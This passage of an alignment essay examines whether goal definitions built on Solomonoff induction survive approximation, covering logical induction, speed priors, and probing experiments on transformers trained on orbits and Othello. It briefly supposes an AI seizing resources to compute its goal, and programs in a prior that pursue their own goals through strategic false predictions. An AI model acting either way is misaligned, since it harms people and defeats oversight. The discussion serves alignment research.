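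The diagonal argument shows that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Different predictors fail on different sequences. Laplace's rule gives each new bit of 101010… a probability of about one half forever, while a context tree soon becomes almost certain of each next bit, and more data won't make their predictions converge. Laplace's rule isn't a serious approximation to Solomonoff induction, but serious approximations also fail on some computable sequences, and one may learn a sequence that another can't. They might differ because they start from different programming languages or cut off the search in different ways.

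Approximations might converge if we accepted only those that rule out the same sequences. But we would then be assuming in advance that those sequences won't occur, and Solomonoff induction was supposed to assume nothing beyond computability.

A defender might reply that the universal prior gives her real beliefs, and that an approximation is only a tool for working them out, like a calculator that rounds its answers. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior. Whatever the agent does comes from a computable process, so it's hard to see what would make the uncomputable prior the agent's.

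Neth shows that agreement isn't guaranteed, but not that good approximations will disagree on data anyone cares about. Li and Teng offer a partial solution, because their bound on average error still applies after a change of reference machine. But if program lengths on the two machines differ by up to c bits, the bound grows to about c + 4^c × η. With a 300-bit difference, 4^c is about 10¹⁸⁰, so the bound is useless unless the approximation is accurate to about 180 decimal places.

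The dilemma applies when the prior is used to guide belief. A definition of a goal doesn't have to be computable, but it also can't rely on convergence, because it is applied to a fixed file.

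## Does reference survive approximation?

A builder can leave an ideal definition unchanged and let the AI estimate what it refers to. The definition still refers to the same person or file, although the AI may be wrong about which one. Alternatively, the builder can replace the universal prior with something a computer can run, but this changes the definition, which may then refer to something else or to nothing.

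### Pursuing a goal that nobody can compute

An AI with Christiano's goal only has to reason about the output of a program X, which simulates Alice and gives her an unlimited computer. A participant in the 2012 discussion of the proposal warned that reasoning alone might not be enough in practice. If running X is the only good way to find out its output, the AI might use up the universe building computers to run it.

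Suppose the AI is sure that one plan would score 0.5, and thinks a second is equally likely to score 0.9 or 0.1. If it chooses now, it can expect 0.5 either way. If it first works out the second plan's score, it can take that plan when the score is 0.9 and the first plan otherwise, which gives an average of 0.7. The calculation therefore raises the expected score by up to 0.2, and the AI has a reason to do it unless the side effects lower the expected score by more than that.

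Those side effects count only if the AI expects X's output to reflect them. Alice would surely give a terrible score to an AI that turned her planet into computers, and any person can see this without running X. So the danger comes from an AI that is powerful enough to seize resources but doesn't know Alice well enough to predict that she would mind. Christiano hoped that an AI as smart as a person would understand this. That seems reasonable for destroying the Earth, but less so for side effects that Alice's friends would argue about.

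Kosoy later raised a problem with the estimate. Predicting exactly where a very long deliberation would end may be infeasible, and she thought it hard to define a valid approximate prediction without first specifying the goal in some other way. For example, a prediction that gets 99% of Alice's words right may leave out the word "not". We already need to know what Alice cares about to decide which errors matter.

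Christiano answered that the AI doesn't have to predict Alice's answer. It can treat the score as an unknown quantity and choose the action with the highest expected score, as in the example above. This is a good answer because the score itself determines how much each error matters. But the AI then needs probabilities for what a fully specified program will output, which ordinary probability theory doesn't provide.

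### Betting on mathematics

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of its output because we haven't seen its input, which might depend on a coin toss. Or we may know the input but not have had time to work out the result, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. The second kind of uncertainty is logical uncertainty, and we can reduce it just by thinking.

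A perfect Bayesian can't have this kind of uncertainty. If A implies B, the laws of probability make B at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is 7. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1+1=2" implies that the digit is 7, and the Bayesian must be at least as sure that the digit is 7 as that 1+1=2.

Garrabrant and colleagues instead treat beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. A slow process proves one theorem after another. Suppose the market always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys a share every day. Once the process proves the statement, the trader makes 50 cents a day forever, having risked only the money spent before then. A trader "exploits" the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is a market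 that no trader can exploit using an efficiently computable strategy.

The paper gives an algorithm that does this. Each day, it admits another trader from an endless list, limits how much each trader can lose, and searches for prices at which the traders' combined purchases on day n can earn at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Their total gains then stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is one dollar.

It follows that the prices converge, and that in the limit they are consistent with one another. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the inductor learns to give a probability of about 10% to each claim that a late digit is a 7. If a program only outputs numbers in a certain range, the inductor learns this without running every case. It also learns to trust its own later beliefs. If it learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 95%, it gives the statement roughly 95% or more now. An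 AI with Christiano's goal needs this last property because its estimate of Alice's score will keep changing as it thinks.

Given enough time, a logical inductor also learns from data as well as the universal prior does. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) calls this "universal empirical induction". The result is consistent with the proof that every computable predictor fails on some sequence, because it holds for the limit of the inductor's beliefs, which no computer reaches.

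None of these guarantees specifies how soon it takes effect. We could replace the prices on the first million days with nonsense and still have a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit in a million days. In the algorithm, a trader has no influence until its turn on the list comes, so if the first trader able to recognise how Alice thinks is number one trillion, the prices can't reflect what it recognises for a trillion days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on the speed of convergence are poor and that the algorithm is impractical. The algorithm also makes no decisions, even about what to think about next.

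Many of the guarantees apply to long sequences of similar statements, but the AI needs to know one particular output. It could study what Alice would answer after one day, two days, four days and so on, and learn the pattern. But if her answer changes only after five hundred years, a trader who foresees the change makes no money from it until the proof arrives, and the AI may already have acted by then.

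A definition that uses the shortest program could also leave the AI permanently unsure what its goal refers to. To be certain that a 10,000-bit program is the shortest one that prints a file, the AI has to rule out every shorter program, including some that run forever although nobody can prove it. Gregory Chaitin proved that no fixed set of consistent axioms can show that a file has no program shorter than n bits once n passes a certain limit. If 10,000 is past that limit, the claim that the program is the shortest is true but unprovable, and a logical inductor's probability for it never gets arbitrarily close to 1. The AI could still maximise the expected score, and its remaining doubt might be tiny, but logical induction doesn't guarantee that.

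### Excluding slow programs

A builder can change the prior to avoid waiting for an approximation to converge. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one participant favours Solomonoff induction with limits on program length and running time. The usual error bound still holds as long as some program within those limits predicts the data well. A critic objects that a time limit will usually exclude our universe, because simulating it takes so much computation.

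A rough calculation supports the critic. Updating each of 10⁸⁰ atoms once for every nanosecond since the universe began would take about 4 × 10¹⁰⁶ steps. A machine that performs 10²¹ operations a second would need about 10⁶⁸ times the age of the universe to finish.

A speed prior penalises slow programs without excluding them, so whether a program that simulates the world remains favoured depends on how long the simulation takes. Under the variant by Filan and colleagues, each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the penalty, so these steps add only about 354 bits. In the earlier example of Alice's brain scans, the program that simulated the world was 92,000 bits shorter than its closest rival, so it would still be strongly favoured. But the 354-bit figure assumes one simple update per atom, which isn't real physics. With known methods, an exact simulation of quantum physics on an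 ordinary computer can take twice as many steps for every particle added. For 10⁸⁰ particles, the penalty would be something like 10⁸⁰ bits, which no saving in length could offset.

The programs that remain are shortcuts, which need not contain the object we mean. Suppose the data come from a camera in Alice's office. A full simulation of the world includes Alice wherever she goes. A shortcut only has to predict the pixels, so it might represent how she looks at her desk and when she usually comes back, but have no part that corresponds to her at the weekend. A goal of keeping her safe would then have nothing to refer to during that time.

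The defender of the cut-off replies that a working predictor is enough, and that science uses shortcuts too. Outside particle physics, most scientists look for better approximations rather than simulate the world from its basic laws. The critic answers that we don't judge scientific theories by the complexity of their approximations. The theory of evolution can be seen as a set of statements about a simulation that nobody could run. When we compare it with its rivals, we consider only the complexity of the theory, not that of the methods we use to work out its consequences.

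The defender is right that reference doesn't require a full simulation. People refer to Alice without modelling her atoms, and a program with a single variable for her would make her much easier to find than a list of 10⁸⁰ atoms would. But the critic is right that the inductor's shortcuts lack a link to what they approximate. An engineer who treats air as a smooth fluid knows that it consists of molecules, so when the approximation fails, she can go back to the molecules and still be talking about the same air. An inductor with a cut-off judges programs only by their output. When one shortcut fails, the weight moves to another, whose variables may have nothing in common with the old ones, so the goal might need a new translation after every such change.

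How much a time limit interferes with reference depends on the definition. Christiano's might even work better with one, because a time limit favours the standalone model of Alice that it requires. QACI has to find a file inside a simulated universe, so it cannot find the file if the time limit rules out every universe like ours.

The critic also asks how we would know that programs that aren't meant to reflect reality have no goals of their own. The defender points to the error bound, but the critic replies that a program with goals could stay well within it by making false predictions only when they were most useful, or only about actions that nobody was likely to take. The critic offers perhaps $400 for a post explaining how the bound excludes such programs. The point about untaken actions is especially serious for an AI with a goal, since it chooses by comparing actions and takes only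 one.

### Planets and board games

We have to find out by experiment which shortcuts a neural network learns. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens. Each example listed the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals, and the network learned to predict the next position. Its predictions were very accurate, with a mean squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet hadn't moved.

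Newton explained these orbits by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned anything similar, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to output the force, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits. A network that already relied on force to predict orbits should need few examples, but this network's answers were poor.

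They then trained it on the strength of the force in a larger set of solar systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and all five were wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. They also tested a very simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and based each answer on the two most similar known cases. The same search found Newton's law from this method's answers every time, so the examples contained enough information to recover the law.

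Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) some complete orbits, with the strength of the force at 10 of the 450 points in each. Most of the models' estimates for the other points were poor. This is weaker evidence, because the test was small, the prompt didn't mention force, and newer models may do better.

The researchers ran similar tests with the board game Othello. Networks trained only on lists of moves from 20 million games chose a legal next move more than 99% of the time. When the researchers then trained one of them to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the reconstructed board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had recovered as much of the board as it needed to predict moves, much as the office shortcut tracks Alice only when she affects the pixels.

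The same experiments also provide evidence that networks represent the board. A transformer trained on the move lists learned to tell which colour had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without that earlier training. So it had learned a good deal about the pieces from the move lists, even if it didn't use the board consistently in new tasks.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure with orbits to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the network began training with no information about which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Even after training, its internal map was rough, with an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. As a result, it couldn't work out distances accurately, let alone forces.

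Liu and colleagues gave their own network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. During training, they added small random errors to the past positions so that the network learned to handle its own mistakes, and they varied how many past positions it was given. They then used linear probes, which fit a weighted sum of a network's internal values to a chosen quantity. The table gives the approximate R² for the best fit.

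| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network with two positions represents the force, as Newton did, while one with a hundred represents the ellipse that the planet follows, as Kepler did. The second predicts more accurately, so a builder who cared only about accuracy would choose the network that represents force less well.

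This is good evidence that an ordinary transformer can represent quantities that never appear in its data. But the task was easier than the original one. Each example had one planet and a sun of fixed mass at a fixed point, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Over a short time step, the force is also nearly proportional to

next position − 2 × current position + previous position.

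A probe could recover something close to the force from a network that stores these three positions, even if the network never used force to make its predictions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the probe also recovered the strength of the force, which isn't a weighted sum of positions. Still, Liu and colleagues relied on probes and didn't repeat the test that the original network failed, so the two results don't directly conflict.

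The disagreement matters less than it seems to for a goal about planets, because Newton and Kepler had different theories about the same planets. Both of Liu's networks receive the planet's position as input, so a goal about that position would have a referent in either network, while a goal about force would have a much clearer referent in one than in the other. Alice is more like force than position, because the network receives pixels from a camera and has to infer that she is there. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found a map of the world inside a language model, which is closer to what a builder needs.

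### What can a probe establish?

A researcher can only use a linear probe to look for something they have already specified. Liu and colleagues could calculate the true force at every point and compare it with the network's internal values. Nobody has a formula for whether Alice is safe, so a builder would have to train the probe on examples labelled by people. The probe might then detect what the labellers would believe instead of whether Alice is safe, which is the problem ARC posed in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

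A probe can be highly accurate and still track the wrong thing. If "the diamond is in the vault" and "the camera shows a diamond" agree in 999 cases out of 1,000, a probe that perfectly tracks the camera is 99.9% accurate about the diamond. The builder can test for this confusion by tampering with the camera, but can't test for confusions nobody has thought of.

A probe that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Vafa and colleagues point out that probes for Othello give different results depending on how the researcher describes the board. One description records whether each piece is black or white, and another records whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between the two, but a linear probe may find only one. A builder who failed to find Alice might likewise have used the wrong description of her.

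Even when a probe succeeds, the network may not use what the probe found. Vafa's test of further training partly avoids this problem because it measures how the network behaves on new tasks, but it also requires the researcher to specify a model of the world in advance. A researcher could learn more by changing the internal value that the probe found and checking whether the predictions change as they would if the object itself had changed. For example, if the value represents Alice's location, changing it from the office to the corridor should make the network predict an empty chair.

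Even that would only show what the value represents in the situations the researcher tried. But such a test can reveal that the network has no representation of Alice when she is at home, and the builder can then collect better data before anyone gives the AI its goal. A builder who relies on an ideal definition can't check it this way, because nobody can run a formula based on the universal prior to find out whether it picks out the hospital's scanner instead of Alice.
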